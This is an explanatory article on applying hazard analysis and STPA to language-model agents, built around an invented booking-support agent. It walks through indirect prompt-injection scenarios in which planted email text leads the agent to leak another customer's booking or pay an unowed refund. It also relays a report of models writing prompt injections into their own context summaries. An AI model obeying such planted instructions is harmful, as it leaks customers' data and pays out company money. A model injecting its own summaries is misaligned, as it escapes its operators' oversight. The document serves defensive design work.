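# Hazard analysis as a security risk assessment for language-model applications

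## What a hazard analysis is and what a language-model application adds

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that identifies, before a system goes into use, which conditions could lead it to cause harm and how to prevent them. Engineers developed the practice for weapons, aircraft and chemical plants. In the 2020s some of them began to apply it to software built around large language models, where the harm is more often a leaked record or a wrong payment than physical damage, and where an attacker may be trying to cause it. A hazard analysis of such software covers much of what a security risk assessment would.

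The support agent, an invented application used as an example here, answers customer email for a company that takes bookings. Each email starts a run. The model reads the email and can call three tools: search_bookings looks up reservations, issue_refund pays money back, and send_mail sends a message. Refunds above 200 euros go to a human approver. A tool gate, a program outside the model, checks each tool call and can allow it, block it or escalate it to a person.

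Suppose a customer writes in about a late confirmation and adds an instruction to complete the request by looking up another named person's booking and including the details in the reply. The model calls search_bookings with that person's name, and the search finds the right booking. The model then writes a polite answer containing the other person's dates and phone number, and send_mail delivers it to the address in the call. The gate checks both calls and allows them because none of its rules compares the customer who wrote in with the customer whose booking is being sent.

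An engineer who inspected the search, the mail server and the gate after the leak would find each working as designed. Whether the model failed depends partly on how failure is defined. The company wanted it to do what customers ask by email, and it carried out a request in an email. But *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) treats a language model as an unreliable component that may ignore its instructions or make up facts, and on that view this model did fail. Calling the leak a model failure does not fix it, however, and the leak also required a search that accepts any name and a mail tool that sends any text.

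### The terms

A language-model application is software in which a large language model reads inputs and produces text or actions that other parts of the software use. The application is an agent if its model chooses and calls tools over several steps, as the support agent's does. The context is all the text the model has when it produces its next output. For the support agent, this is the operator's instructions, the customer's email and the results of earlier tool calls. Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow instructions its operator did not give. It is indirect when it arrives in a document, an email or a tool result, as the planted line above does.

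The application is a better unit of analysis than the model. Red Hat, a software company, argues in an undated post that a model by itself takes in bytes and outputs bytes, which gives an attacker little to exploit, and that security problems start when other software uses the output.

The remaining terms come from safety engineering. A loss is an outcome that stakeholders will not accept. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook on one of the methods below, list the leak of sensitive information as a loss alongside death and property damage, so the vocabulary already covers security. An unsafe state, which they call a hazard, is a condition of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. In their example of a nuclear plant, the unsafe state is the release of radioactive material, because the engineers do not control the wind or the nearby city, which also affect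 whether anybody dies.

For the support agent, one unsafe state is that a message to one customer contains another customer's booking. The system is in that state even if the message lands in an abandoned mailbox and harms nobody. A disturbance is an influence that the controller did not choose and that pushes the system towards an unsafe state. It can be malicious, like the planted line, or accidental, like two customers having the same name, and either can produce the same message. A safety constraint is a condition the system must meet to stay out of the unsafe state, and a mitigation is a design change or control that enforces the constraint or limits the loss.

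### The control loop

Here, a controller is the part of a control loop that issues commands to a controlled process and receives feedback about it. In a heating system, for example, the thermostat is the controller, "heat on" and "heat off" are its commands, the room temperature is the process, and the thermometer reading is the feedback. Leveson and Thomas add the process model, which is the controller's current representation of the process. Feedback updates the model, and the controller uses it to choose the next command. If somebody hangs the thermostat above a radiator, its model will wrongly show that the whole room is warm. The thermostat will then turn off the heat while the far end is still cold, even though the thermometer, switch and boiler all work.

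Leveson and Thomas explain the loss of the Mars Polar Lander the same way. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines when sensitive sensors on the legs signalled touchdown. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it, and the software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) argues more generally that software does not wear out like a valve, and that it contributes to losses mostly by doing what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe.

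In the support agent, the language model is the controller and its tool calls are the commands. The controlled process consists of the booking records, the company's money and the outgoing mail. Tool results are the feedback, and the context roughly serves as the process model. The gate and the human approver are higher-level controllers of the language model's commands.

An email can change the model's goal, and most of the security problem comes from this. The comparison with the thermostat fails here, because a faulty thermometer can give the thermostat a false temperature, but no reading changes its target temperature.

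### Components, control and attackers

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from components. The analyst lists the ways each one can fail, traces each failure up to its effect on the whole system, and ranks the results. The method came out of US military reliability work after the Second World War. The armed forces issued a procedure in 1949, and NASA contractors were using variants by the early 1960s. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) set out a version that engineers kept using after it was formally cancelled in 1998. The 1980 text explicitly excludes software, though practitioners have since made versions that cover it. An FMEA of the support agent would readily identify a search that returns nothing or a mail server that is down. It would identify the leak only if the analyst listed "follows an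 instruction in a customer's email" as a way the model can fail.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is based on STAMP, an accident model that Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, published in a 2004 paper. Psych Safety's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, a summary of that paper, gives her two objections to older models that treat an accident as a chain of failures: analysts choose where to stop tracing the chain back, usually for convenience, and such models don't explain well the accidents that arise among parts that all worked. STAMP instead treats a loss as the result of inadequate control over the whole system. STPA applies this idea by working back from losses to unsafe states, then using a diagram of the control loops to find which commands would be unsafe and why someone might give them. In 2013 William Young and Leveson extended STPA to deliberate attacks,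 calling the extension STPA-Sec. The extension is natural because an adversary who blocks a needed command or injects a harmful one leaves the system in the same unsafe state as an accident would.

Leveson and Thomas, who advocate STPA, wrote in 2018 that in every comparison with older methods it had found all the causes the others found and many more, in less time and for less money. Eight years later, Leveson describes scientific evaluations of the new tools as only beginning, and her later statement is the safer one to rely on.

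Threat modelling comes from application security and starts from attackers. Analysts work out what an attacker could do to the system, by which routes, and what to do about it. They can use aids such as STRIDE, a checklist of kinds of attack, and attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into steps. Analysts modelling threats to the support agent would probably find the planted line within minutes, because anybody can send the company an email. They would be less likely to find the problem of the two customers with the same name, because it involves no attacker.

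### An early hazard analysis of a language model

Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, applied hazard analysis to Codex, OpenAI's model for writing program code. A hazard analysis normally assumes that the engineers know what the system can do and how it fails. Nobody knew this well for Codex, so the researchers measured its abilities before listing any hazards. Codex handled relations between two or three variables but struggled with four or more. It produced no correct solution to the tasks that needed concurrent processes to take turns safely.

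They also found the standard severity scales too narrow, since these mostly cover injuries and damage. They defined four losses for language models: direct harm; incitement, manipulation or radicalisation; discriminatory harm; and errors of judgement with real consequences. They then gave each hazard a severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and a likelihood from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Together, the two ratings form an index that determines who may accept the risk. They rated their three published sample hazards as follows.

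| Hazard | Index before controls | Index after controls | Decision rule after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex helps laymen or hostile groups build weapons or aerospace systems | 1E | 3E | Acceptable with management review |
| Codex writes code that encodes bias against some groups | 2B | 2C | Undesirable; upper management decides |
| Codex continues buggy code with more bugs | 2B | 2C | Undesirable; upper management decides |

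Both hazards at 2B began in the band that calls for stopping operations, and the controls moved them only one band down. The weapons hazard was in the same band before and after the controls. One would expect its main control, rate limiting, to make a disaster less likely, but the index shows a drop in severity instead. The ratings in the grid are therefore judgements, and Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that how far each control lowers the index is an open question. Other applications can still adopt the practice of tying each hazard to a loss, a control and a way to check the control.

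Less of the content carries over to the support agent, because it sends the mail itself. Codex mainly offered code to a programmer, who could read it before it ran.

### What strains all of the methods

A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. By contrast, a program that queries a database can pass the command and the customer's name separately, so that a command hidden in the name is treated as part of the name. Developers can mark which part of the model's context came from the operator and train the model to give that part priority, but this doesn't guarantee that it will. Red Hat makes the stronger claim that prompt injection is intrinsic to language models, that no patch can fully fix it, and that some input will always get round any restriction. Its post offers no experiment to support "always", but as long as nobody can show that the model will refuse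 injected instructions, a designer has to treat its output as untrusted until something else has checked it.

A language model can treat text it reads as a command, which blurs distinctions that the analysis methods depend on. In an STPA diagram, commands go down and feedback comes up, but a search result containing a sentence written by a stranger is feedback that may act as a command. An FMEA is meant to find broken parts, but there may be none. In a threat model, every field that an outsider can fill in becomes a way into the system, including the notes on an old booking.

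Output also varies between runs. Khlaaf and colleagues define a nondeterministic algorithm as one that can give different outputs for the same input, and name machine learning as an extreme case. Small changes in input matter too, and one word often decided whether Codex got a task right. So passing a test once shows little. Suppose the planted email leads to a leak with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* test runs show no leak is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 percent, an invented figure, 100 test runs will show no leak about 37 percent of the time, and a team needs roughly 300 runs without a leak to rule out a rate that high with 95 percent confidence. An attacker who sends the same email 100 times has about a 63 percent chance of causing at least one leak.

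And *p* applies to only one wording of the email. The attacker can look for one that works more often, so *p* is a poor substitute for the failure rate of a relay or a pump. Before language models were widely used, Leveson and Thomas had already pointed out that multiplying failure probabilities assumes that failures are random events with a stable pattern, and that software and people do not behave that way.

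Finally, the provider can change the model. Many teams rent their model over a network from the company that trained it, and that company may update or retire a version while the team's own code stays the same. Hong and colleagues analyse a similar problem in an assistant that recommends hiking trails. They represent the developers' own change of model version or prompt as a command in the control structure, which is unsafe if it comes before anyone has analysed its effects. A change by the provider is harder to handle because the command comes from outside the team.

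The findings of a hazard analysis can quickly become outdated. The Codex analysis rated the weapons hazard improbable because Codex could then write only small, tightly specified pieces of code, and it warned that the risk might grow as the model advanced. Leveson observes that accidents usually follow some change, planned or not, and recommends recording the assumptions on which a design's safety depends and monitoring whether they remain true. For the support agent, one such assumption would be that the model ignores requests for other people's bookings, and the team would have to test it again with every new version of the model.

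## Losses, unsafe states and the control structure

STPA starts by identifying the losses the analysis should prevent. Leveson and Thomas list the stakeholders, write down what each one values, and turn each value into a loss. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same procedure to agents and separates direct stakeholders, who use the agent, from indirect ones, who don't use it but are affected by it. For the support agent, the easiest stakeholder to overlook is a customer who never wrote in but whose booking is in the records. She is harmed if a stranger receives it.

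| Stakeholder | What they value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Customer who writes in | A correct answer, and money back when it is due | L-1: A customer goes without an answer, a booking or money that the company owes |
| Other customers with bookings | Privacy | L-2: Personal data reaches somebody with no right to it |
| Company | Its money | L-3: The company pays out money it does not owe |
| Company | Its reputation | L-4: Customers stop trusting the company with their bookings |
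| Human approver | Being able to answer for each approved payment | L-3 again |

*E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) applies STPA to software that shortlists job applicants, and counts lost fairness and lost reputation among the losses. A loss should name neither a component nor a cause. "The model leaks data" is a poor entry because a faulty search could leak the same data and harm the customer just as much. The team should also write down any loss it decides to leave out. Every later result traces back to one or more losses, so ranking the losses gives the team a first ranking of those results.

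### Four unsafe states

Next come the unsafe states. "Aircraft in flight" is a condition that could lead to a loss, but Leveson and Thomas exclude it because an unsafe state must also be something the designers want to prevent, and an aircraft that never flies is no use to anybody. They suggest keeping the list to about seven to ten states at most, each with its losses in brackets. Four will do for the support agent:

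- H-1: A message to one customer contains another customer's booking. [L-2, L-4]
- H-2: The refunds paid on a booking add up to more than the company owes on it. [L-3]
- H-3: A customer's request has gone two working days with neither an answer nor a handover to a person. [L-1, L-4]
- H-4: A message to a customer contradicts the booking record or the refund terms. [L-1, L-4]

Somebody with access to the records could check each of these. H-1 requires comparing the recipient with the owner of the booking, H-2 requires adding up payments, and H-3 requires comparing two timestamps (the two-day limit is invented, like the rest of the example). H-4 takes the most work, because a person or program has to read the message.

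H-2 refers to a total because the human approver sees only individual refunds above 200 euros. Six refunds of 190 euros on one booking come to 1,140 euros, and none of them reaches the approver. H-3 is included because an agent that refused every request would avoid the other three unsafe states.

The analyst derives a safety constraint by inverting an unsafe state. H-1 becomes "a message to a customer must not contain another customer's booking". A second kind of constraint applies when prevention fails and such a message goes out. The company must then find out and limit the damage. Neither constraint mentions a filter or a human reviewer. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a solution this early because the team may then overlook a better one.

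### The data leak as a formula

H-1 is awkward to guard against directly, because by the time it is true the message already exists and may have left. A designer needs a condition that becomes true earlier. Take one run of the agent at one moment, and let

- U mean that untrusted text is in the context,
- P mean that other people's private data is in the context,
- E mean that an outward channel is open, so that text from the run can reach somebody outside the company.

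The system is in the unsafe state when U, P and E are all true. In the worst case, somebody wrote the untrusted text to get the data out, and the model has everything it needs to do that. The design must keep at least one of the three conditions false at all times to avoid this state.

U is always true for the support agent, because each run starts with a customer's email that stays in the context, and anybody can send one. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) likewise classes tools that read emails and attachments as untrusted, because outsiders write the content these tools return. Filtering out suspicious emails doesn't change this, because U still holds for every email the filter lets through.

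*What Guides the Agent?* (2026) writes an agent's tool call as y = F(q, C), where q is the user's request and C is the context from outside sources, and assumes that q is trusted and C is not. But the support agent's request is an email from a customer, who is a stranger, so both inputs are untrusted. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) fits the support agent better, because it allows for an attacker who controls the task itself.

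With U fixed, the unsafe state shrinks to P and E, and the design has to remove one of them.

Restricting send_mail to the address the email came from doesn't remove E, because a reply is still an outward channel and the sender may be the person who wants the data. The restriction does stop some attacks, such as a planted note on an old booking that tells the model to forward data to a third address.

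P is easier to remove. To answer a customer, the agent needs only that customer's own booking. If search_bookings returned only the bookings of the customer who wrote in, the planted request for another person's booking would return nothing. The search would need better proof of identity than the "from" line of an email, which is easy to forge. A booking for four people also contains the details of three others, so "other people" has to mean people whose data the sender has no right to see.

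| Design | Can P hold? | Is E open? | Can the unsafe state occur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent as first described | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| send_mail writes only to the sender | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| search_bookings returns only the sender's bookings | No | Yes | No |
| A person reads every message before it goes out | Yes | Only past the reader | Only if the reader misses something |

"P and E" also covers the accident with two customers of the same name. If the search returns both bookings, P is true even without an attack. In an application whose input is all trusted, U would be false, so the full formula would not cover such accidents. For example, the calendar agent of Doshi and colleagues reveals a medical appointment to coworkers without an attacker.

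### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two published rules have nearly the same form. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software blogger who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. He counts almost anything as external communication, including loading an image or offering a link to click. So if the support agent's emails can contain an image whose web address the model writes, even an email to an innocent customer could carry data to an attacker.

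Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated this kind of theft, among them Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and ChatGPT. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of these flaws, usually by closing the route out, which removed E. He collected the cases himself, and they don't show how common the flaw is, but they do show that the combination occurs in products from large companies. Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* (2026), an index page on his weblog, still gives the same three conditions.

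His term "private data" covers more than P. He writes mainly for people who want to keep their own data from outsiders, whereas the support agent has to give an outsider some of the data. As he words the three properties, the agent has all of them even if it can look up only the sender's bookings.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

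- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run without a person's approval or another reliable check. The name comes from a 2019 guideline for the Chromium browser that code should combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (quoted by Willison, 2025, in *Chromium Docs*).

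Meta describes three ways to make an assistant that manages a user's inbox comply with the rule. The assistant can read mail only from trusted senders, work without sensitive data, or send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The support agent has to accept mail from strangers and see bookings, and it usually replies to those strangers, so only the human check remains. Taken literally, the rule requires a person to check every reply, even when the agent's search is so narrow that no other customer's data can enter the context. This is stricter than necessary for preventing the data leak alone.

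Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session, for instance by permanently giving up external communication before it opens internal systems. The support agent could similarly lose access to send_mail as soon as a search returned someone else's booking. The customer would then get no reply from that run, so a person would have to take over to avoid H-3.

Neither rule depends on whether the model would obey a planted instruction. Willison (2025), in the series of posts *Prompt injection*, gives a reason to leave that question out. He describes *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its own restrictions). Most of the defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks, but most failed more than 90 percent of the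 time against attackers who could adapt and try again.

### A refund with no private data

Suppose a customer lies, writing that he cancelled in time and is owed 180 euros. The model treats the claim as true and calls issue_refund. No approver sees the payment because it is below the threshold. The company loses 180 euros even though U and P and E is false throughout, since nobody else's data was in the context or left the company.

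The trifecta misses this case, and Willison acknowledges that it covers only data theft. He welcomed the Rule of Two because property C includes changing state. But he objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", even though untrustworthy inputs combined with the power to change state can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers access to any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter to its user's security, as in a sealed test environment. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk" in the diagram.

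The reply works for the refund. A system that pays out the company's money is sensitive, so the support agent has B as well as A and C, and the rule requires supervision. But it also means that any tool that can change an important system satisfies both B and C. For such tools, the rule of two out of three reduces to not letting untrusted text trigger consequential actions without a check. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) states the two cases separately: a prompt injection that does real harm must either move private data to an unauthorised place or let untrusted content trigger a capability that the agent was not supposed to have.

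Widening only the third condition is not enough. *ASTELD* (2026) reports a Microsoft analysis of OpenClaw, an agent with access to a user's device. The analysis uses a trifecta that includes acting on external services as well as communicating with them. This trifecta still requires access to private data, so it does not cover the false refund claim either.

For refunds, H-2 remains the right unsafe state, and the team has to find a way to compare each payment with what the company owes. A second formula, U and W, where W means that issue_refund can pay without a check outside the model, would not work as an unsafe state. The company chose to let the agent pay small refunds unsupervised, so U and W is true during normal operation and fails for the same reason as "aircraft in flight". U and P and E avoids this problem because the agent never needs other people's data to do its job.

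### Drawing the control structure

The second step of STPA is to draw a diagram of who controls whom, with those who have more authority placed higher. The operator, the company team that runs the agent, is at the top. Below it are the approver, the tool gate, the model and finally the tools, which act on the booking records, the company's money and the outgoing mail.

| Controller | Commands going down | Feedback coming up |
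|---|---|---|
| Operator | Refund policy for the approver, rules for the gate, instructions for the model | Logs of runs, refund totals, complaints |
| Approver | Approve or refuse a refund above 200 euros | The proposed refund and the reason for it |
| Tool gate | Allow, block or escalate a tool call | The proposed call and its arguments |
| Model | search_bookings, issue_refund, send_mail | Search results, payment confirmations, delivery notices |

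In the control structure, the gate is above the model because it has authority over the model's calls. A network diagram would show the gate between the model and the tools, because every call passes through it. Leveson and Thomas stress that a control structure shows functions, not physical connections.

The customer is outside this hierarchy, and the email is neither a command nor feedback within it. Leveson and Thomas allow for such inputs, and they distinguish control from the ability to trigger a response. A pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control react but has no authority over it. Similarly, a customer can ask for a refund and get one without having authority over the agent. A prompt injection succeeds when the model treats this kind of input as if it came from a higher level of the hierarchy.

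The analyst uses a controller's responsibilities to work out which feedback it needs. If the gate is responsible for preventing H-1, it needs feedback on who wrote in and whose bookings the model has read. A call to send_mail contains an address and some text, which establish neither fact. The diagram therefore needs two more upward arrows to the gate, one from the mail server with the sender's identity and one from the search with the owner of each booking it returned.

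Neither arrow may pass through the model. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* treats everything the model writes into a tool call as untrusted, and has the surrounding platform attach the agent's identity separately, because an agent that could state its own identity could claim wider permissions. The customer's identity needs the same protection. The support agent's login to the booking system doesn't supply it, because that login may open every booking, while this run concerns one customer. OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), notes that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised, and tells security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent is acting.

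If the approver judges a refund by a summary that the model wrote, an email that misled the model will probably mislead the approver as well. The approver needs to see the booking record and the earlier refunds directly.

### Why the model is an odd controller

The support agent's context serves as its process model, and strangers write part of it, whereas a thermostat's designers decide which sensor it reads. Doshi and colleagues point out that agents often add tool outputs to the context, where those outputs can influence all later reasoning. If a search returns a note that a customer left on a booking last year, the note can therefore affect a refund several steps later.

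*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) separates two ways in which such text can do harm. In attribution confusion, the model mistakes data for an instruction. In judgment manipulation, the model treats the data as data, but the data distorts its decision. The false refund claim is an example of judgment manipulation, because the model followed only the operator's instructions but relied on a customer's false statement when it issued the refund. A model that never confused instructions with data could have made the same error. The paper proposes that decisions should depend only on the parts of untrusted data that are relevant to the task. This would not have prevented the refund, since a customer's account of a cancellation is relevant to it. Comparing the claim with the booking record would show that it was false.

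An agent is also harder to inspect than a thermostat. An engineer can log and read the whole context, but cannot tell from the text which parts the model treated as true or is about to act on. When the context gets too long during a run, many agent systems have the model summarise what has happened so far and continue from the summary, a step called compaction. Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*, relays a report from OpenAI that some of its models in training had written prompt injections for themselves into these summaries. A support agent that handles one email per run may never need compaction, but a team with longer runs should draw the summary in the control structure as another input that can be wrong.

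*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) concludes that the model should only propose actions, while a small layer of ordinary software decides which ones to permit. Every action that matters for security has to pass through that layer. In the support agent, the gate is that layer, and the model remains in the diagram as the controller that chooses the tool calls.

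### Common mistakes

Leveson and Thomas recommend that the system boundary include every part over which the designers have some control. For the support agent, that means all the tools and the approver's procedure, but not the customer's mailbox. Some teams draw the boundary around the model alone. Their unsafe states then describe only text, such as "the model produces a harmful answer", and the analysis leaves out the search, the gate and the mail tool. It also leaves out the easiest fixes, such as narrowing search_bookings, which requires no change to the model.

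Missing feedback is harder to notice, because a diagram with only downward arrows can look finished. If the operator can learn of H-1 only when the person who received the wrong booking complains, the leak can go on for months, and an attacker who asked for the data will not complain. A feedback arrow shows only that the design includes a channel. In the later steps of STPA, the analyst still has to examine what happens if the feedback is late or wrong.

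The wording of the unsafe states causes trouble too, especially among people who come from security or from component-based methods.

| First attempt | Problem | Replace with |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker plants instructions in an email | Describes an attack, so the accident with two customers of the same name drops out | H-1 |
| The model invents a refund rule | Describes a component failure, so a double payment after a slow confirmation drops out | H-2 |
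| The agent handles bookings unsafely | "Unsafely" leaves open what to check | H-1 or H-4 |
| The agent can pay refunds | Describes the agent's normal work | H-2 |

The attack in the first row and the failure in the second belong in the analysis as causes, which the team looks for in the later steps of STPA. If the team then finds a harmful command that leads to none of the four unsafe states, a state is missing and the team should add it.

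## Unsafe actions and the disturbances that cause them

In the third step of STPA, the analyst takes each command in the control structure and looks for situations in which it would put the system into an unsafe state. Leveson and Thomas call a command in such a situation an unsafe control action. The definition includes the situation because engineers would never design in a command that was always unsafe. For example, the company wants the support agent to call issue_refund on most days, but the call is unsafe when the company owes nothing on the booking.

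### Four ways a command can be unsafe

A command can lead to an unsafe state in four ways:

1. The controller does not give it.
2. The controller gives it.
3. The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The controller stops it too soon or keeps it up too long.

Leveson and Thomas illustrate four ways a computer's control of a system can be unsafe, using the computer that automatically brakes an airliner's wheels after touchdown. It can fail to brake on landing, brake during a normal take-off, start braking too late, or stop braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed. The fourth way applies only to commands that last for some time. If the computer sent separate signals to start and stop braking, neither would have a duration, and stopping too soon would count as a timing error, because the computer sent the stop signal too early.

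Leveson and Thomas say that these four categories provably cover every way a command can be unsafe. The analyst still has to identify the situations in which a refund is wrong, and nobody can prove that the analyst has thought of them all.

A command that includes a quantity can also be unsafe because the quantity is too large, too small or in the wrong direction, as when uneven braking turns the aircraft. The amount of a refund fits this scheme well, but the text of an email doesn't, because it has no scale on which it could be too high or too low. For send_mail, the analyst does better to start from the unsafe states and ask which texts would produce them.

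An unsafe control action has five parts. In "the model gives issue_refund when the company owes nothing on the booking [H-2]", they are the controller ("the model"), the way it acts ("gives"), the command ("issue_refund"), the situation ("owes nothing on the booking") and the unsafe state ("H-2"). The situation has to be the actual one, not what the model believes. "The model issues a refund when it wrongly treats the customer as entitled to one" includes a cause, the model's mistake, so an analyst who wrote it would overlook wrong refunds with other causes. "The model issues a refund that costs the company money" gives only the result, so nobody can tell which refunds to prevent.

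### Twenty cells for the support agent

The support agent's three tool calls, the approver's approval and the gate's block make five commands. Each can be unsafe in four ways, so the table has 20 cells to examine. The approver needs no separate method, since Leveson and Thomas fill in the same kind of table for a flight crew's command to switch off the brake computer.

The five cells for "stopped too soon or kept up too long" do not apply because none of these commands has a duration. A tool call happens once, an approval releases one refund, and a block stops one call. The table shows the other 15 cells. Each cell completes a sentence, so the first reads "the model does not call search_bookings before answering a question about a booking".

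| Command | Not given | Given | Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| search_bookings (model) | before answering a question about a booking [H-4] | for a person whose bookings the sender has no right to see [H-1] | only after paying the refund that the record should have supported [H-2] |
| issue_refund (model) | when the company owes the refund and has told the customer so [none of the four] | when the company owes nothing on the booking [H-2] | again, before confirmation of the first payment arrives [H-2] |
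| send_mail (model) | when a customer is waiting and no person has taken over [H-3] | with another customer's booking in the text [H-1] | to announce a refund before the approver has decided on it [H-4] |
| approve (approver) | when the company owes the refund and has told the customer so [none of the four] | when the company does not owe the refund [H-2] | after a colleague has already repaid the customer by hand [H-2] |
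| block (gate) | when a message contains another customer's booking [H-1] | when a message is a correct answer and no person takes over [H-3] | after the mail server has accepted a message with another customer's booking [H-1] |

Two cells lead to none of the four unsafe states. Suppose the model correctly writes to a customer that the company owes her 150 euros, and then never calls issue_refund. She has an answer, so H-3 is false, and the answer agrees with the record and the terms, so H-4 is false too. She still doesn't get her money, which is loss L-1. The list of unsafe states was therefore incomplete, and the team should add a fifth:

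- H-5: A refund that the company owes is still unpaid after the date promised in its terms. [L-1, L-4]

Leveson and Thomas advise rechecking every cell marked "not applicable", because a small design change can make it apply. If the company let the approver release all refunds for a day during a strike, that approval would have a duration and could stay in force too long. Duration also matters when a gate switches off send_mail for the rest of a run. If the gate lifted the block too soon, data could leak, and if it never lifted it, the customer might wait for days.

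STPA assumes the worst case, so an unsafe action stays in the table even if a safeguard might stop it. For example, the gate might stop a message with another customer's booking, but the analysis assumes that the gate misses it. The gate's own row is useful because blocking can also be unsafe. A gate that blocks correct replies without alerting anybody causes H-3.

Inverting a cell gives a constraint on its controller, such as "the model must not call issue_refund when the company owes nothing on the booking". Engineers can program such a constraint into a brake computer, but a team can only write it into a model's instructions, which the model may not follow. Each constraint on the model therefore needs a matching constraint in the gate or the tools.

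### From an unsafe command to its causes

In the fourth step, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could occur. Leveson and Thomas distinguish two kinds. In one, the controller gives an unsafe command or withholds a necessary one. In the other, the controller acts correctly, but the rest of the system doesn't carry out the action properly.

For the first kind, they list four general causes: the controller breaks down, its algorithm is unsuitable, another controller sends it an unsafe command, or its process model is wrong. A process model can be wrong because the feedback was false, came late or never arrived, because the controller misread or ignored correct feedback, or because the designers never provided any feedback.

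For example, when the anti-skid system briefly releases and reapplies the brakes, the measured wheel speed can momentarily drop to zero. Although this reading is correct for the wheels, the brake computer may wrongly register that the aircraft has stopped and fail to brake while it is still rolling down the runway.

In the second kind of scenario, the computer orders braking and the brakes grip, but the wheels slide on a wet runway. For the support agent, suppose the model writes a correct reply and correctly calls send_mail. The mail server accepts the message, so the model receives feedback that the call succeeded, but the message bounces an hour later because the customer's mailbox is full. If nobody reads the bounce, the system is in H-3 after two working days.

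Leveson and Thomas warn against listing single factors such as "sensor failure" instead of writing whole scenarios. An analyst who does this misses combinations of factors and produces something close to an FMEA of single failures. The two scenarios below therefore trace the causes around the whole control loop.

### A refund issued on injected instructions

The unsafe control action is that the model gives issue_refund when the company owes nothing on the booking.

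A customer cancels a 190-euro booking at a fare that the terms exclude from refunds. Her email contains what looks like an internal notice saying that the company now refunds this fare and that agents should pay before they reply. The model looks up the booking and receives a correct record, including the fare. It treats the notice as an instruction from the operator and calls issue_refund for 190 euros. The gate allows the call because the amount is below the 200-euro limit. The system is now in H-2, and the operator sees the payment only as part of a total that is 190 euros too high.

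The notice fits two of the causes that Leveson and Thomas list. The controller mistook it for something else, which they count as a flaw in the process model. It is also an adversary's change to the control algorithm, because the operator's instructions help determine which tool the model calls next. These would be different faults with different repairs in a brake computer, where the program and sensor readings are separate, but in the support agent both come from the same paragraph in the context. The analyst can list the notice under either cause, as long as it isn't left out.

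In this scenario, the gate did not have the amount that the company owed. If it could get that figure from the booking system, it could enforce the constraint that total refunds on a booking never exceed it. Better search results would not have helped, because the record was already correct. Lowering the approval limit to 150 euros would have caught this refund but not one of 140 euros.

That constraint would also prevent an accidental double refund. Suppose the payment service is slow and the model, having received no confirmation, calls issue_refund again. If the gate checks only confirmed payments, it will miss the first refund and allow the second. The gate therefore has to count refunds it has allowed that are not yet confirmed. An analyst who considered only the attack could easily miss this requirement.

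### An approval based on an incomplete summary

Here the approver gives approval when the company does not owe the refund.

A customer cancels a 340-euro booking ten days before arrival. The terms allow a full refund up to fourteen days before arrival and no refund after that. The model overlooks the deadline and calls issue_refund, and the gate escalates the call because the amount is above 200 euros. The approver sees the model's summary of a long email exchange. The summary correctly gives the customer's reason for cancelling (illness), their four earlier bookings and their request for 340 euros, but it omits the cancellation date. The approver assumes the customer cancelled in time and approves the refund, which puts the system into H-2.

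Leveson and Thomas mention sensors that report correct but misleading information, such as a wheel speed of zero when the wheels have locked but the aircraft is still moving. The summary misleads the approver in the same way, because the approver's sensor is the same model that proposed the refund.

The analyst then has to explain why the approver didn't open the booking record. In this example, the company's written procedure doesn't include that step, and the screen shows only the summary, the amount and a button. Leveson and Thomas give a similar scenario in which a flight crew sees a fault indication but leaves the brake computer on, because the operating procedures don't include switching it off. Telling the approver to be more careful would be a weak fix, because even a careful reader couldn't find the date in the summary.

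A dishonest customer could produce the same approval on purpose by asking the model in the email to leave out the cancellation date. In both cases, a direct view of the booking record would help if it showed the date beside the refund terms.

### Where disturbances enter the loop

An analyst who repeats this exercise for every cell will meet the same disturbances many times. Grouping them by where they enter the loop saves work. The examples in the table below are invented.

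| Entry point | Disturbance | Example | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Injected instructions | An email contains a false notice about refunds | Both |
| Inputs | Ambiguous text | A customer with two bookings writes "cancel my booking" | Both |
| Stored material | Poisoned document or memory | A note on an old booking tells the model to forward data | Malicious |
| Stored material | Outdated document | A help page still gives last year's refund terms | Accidental |
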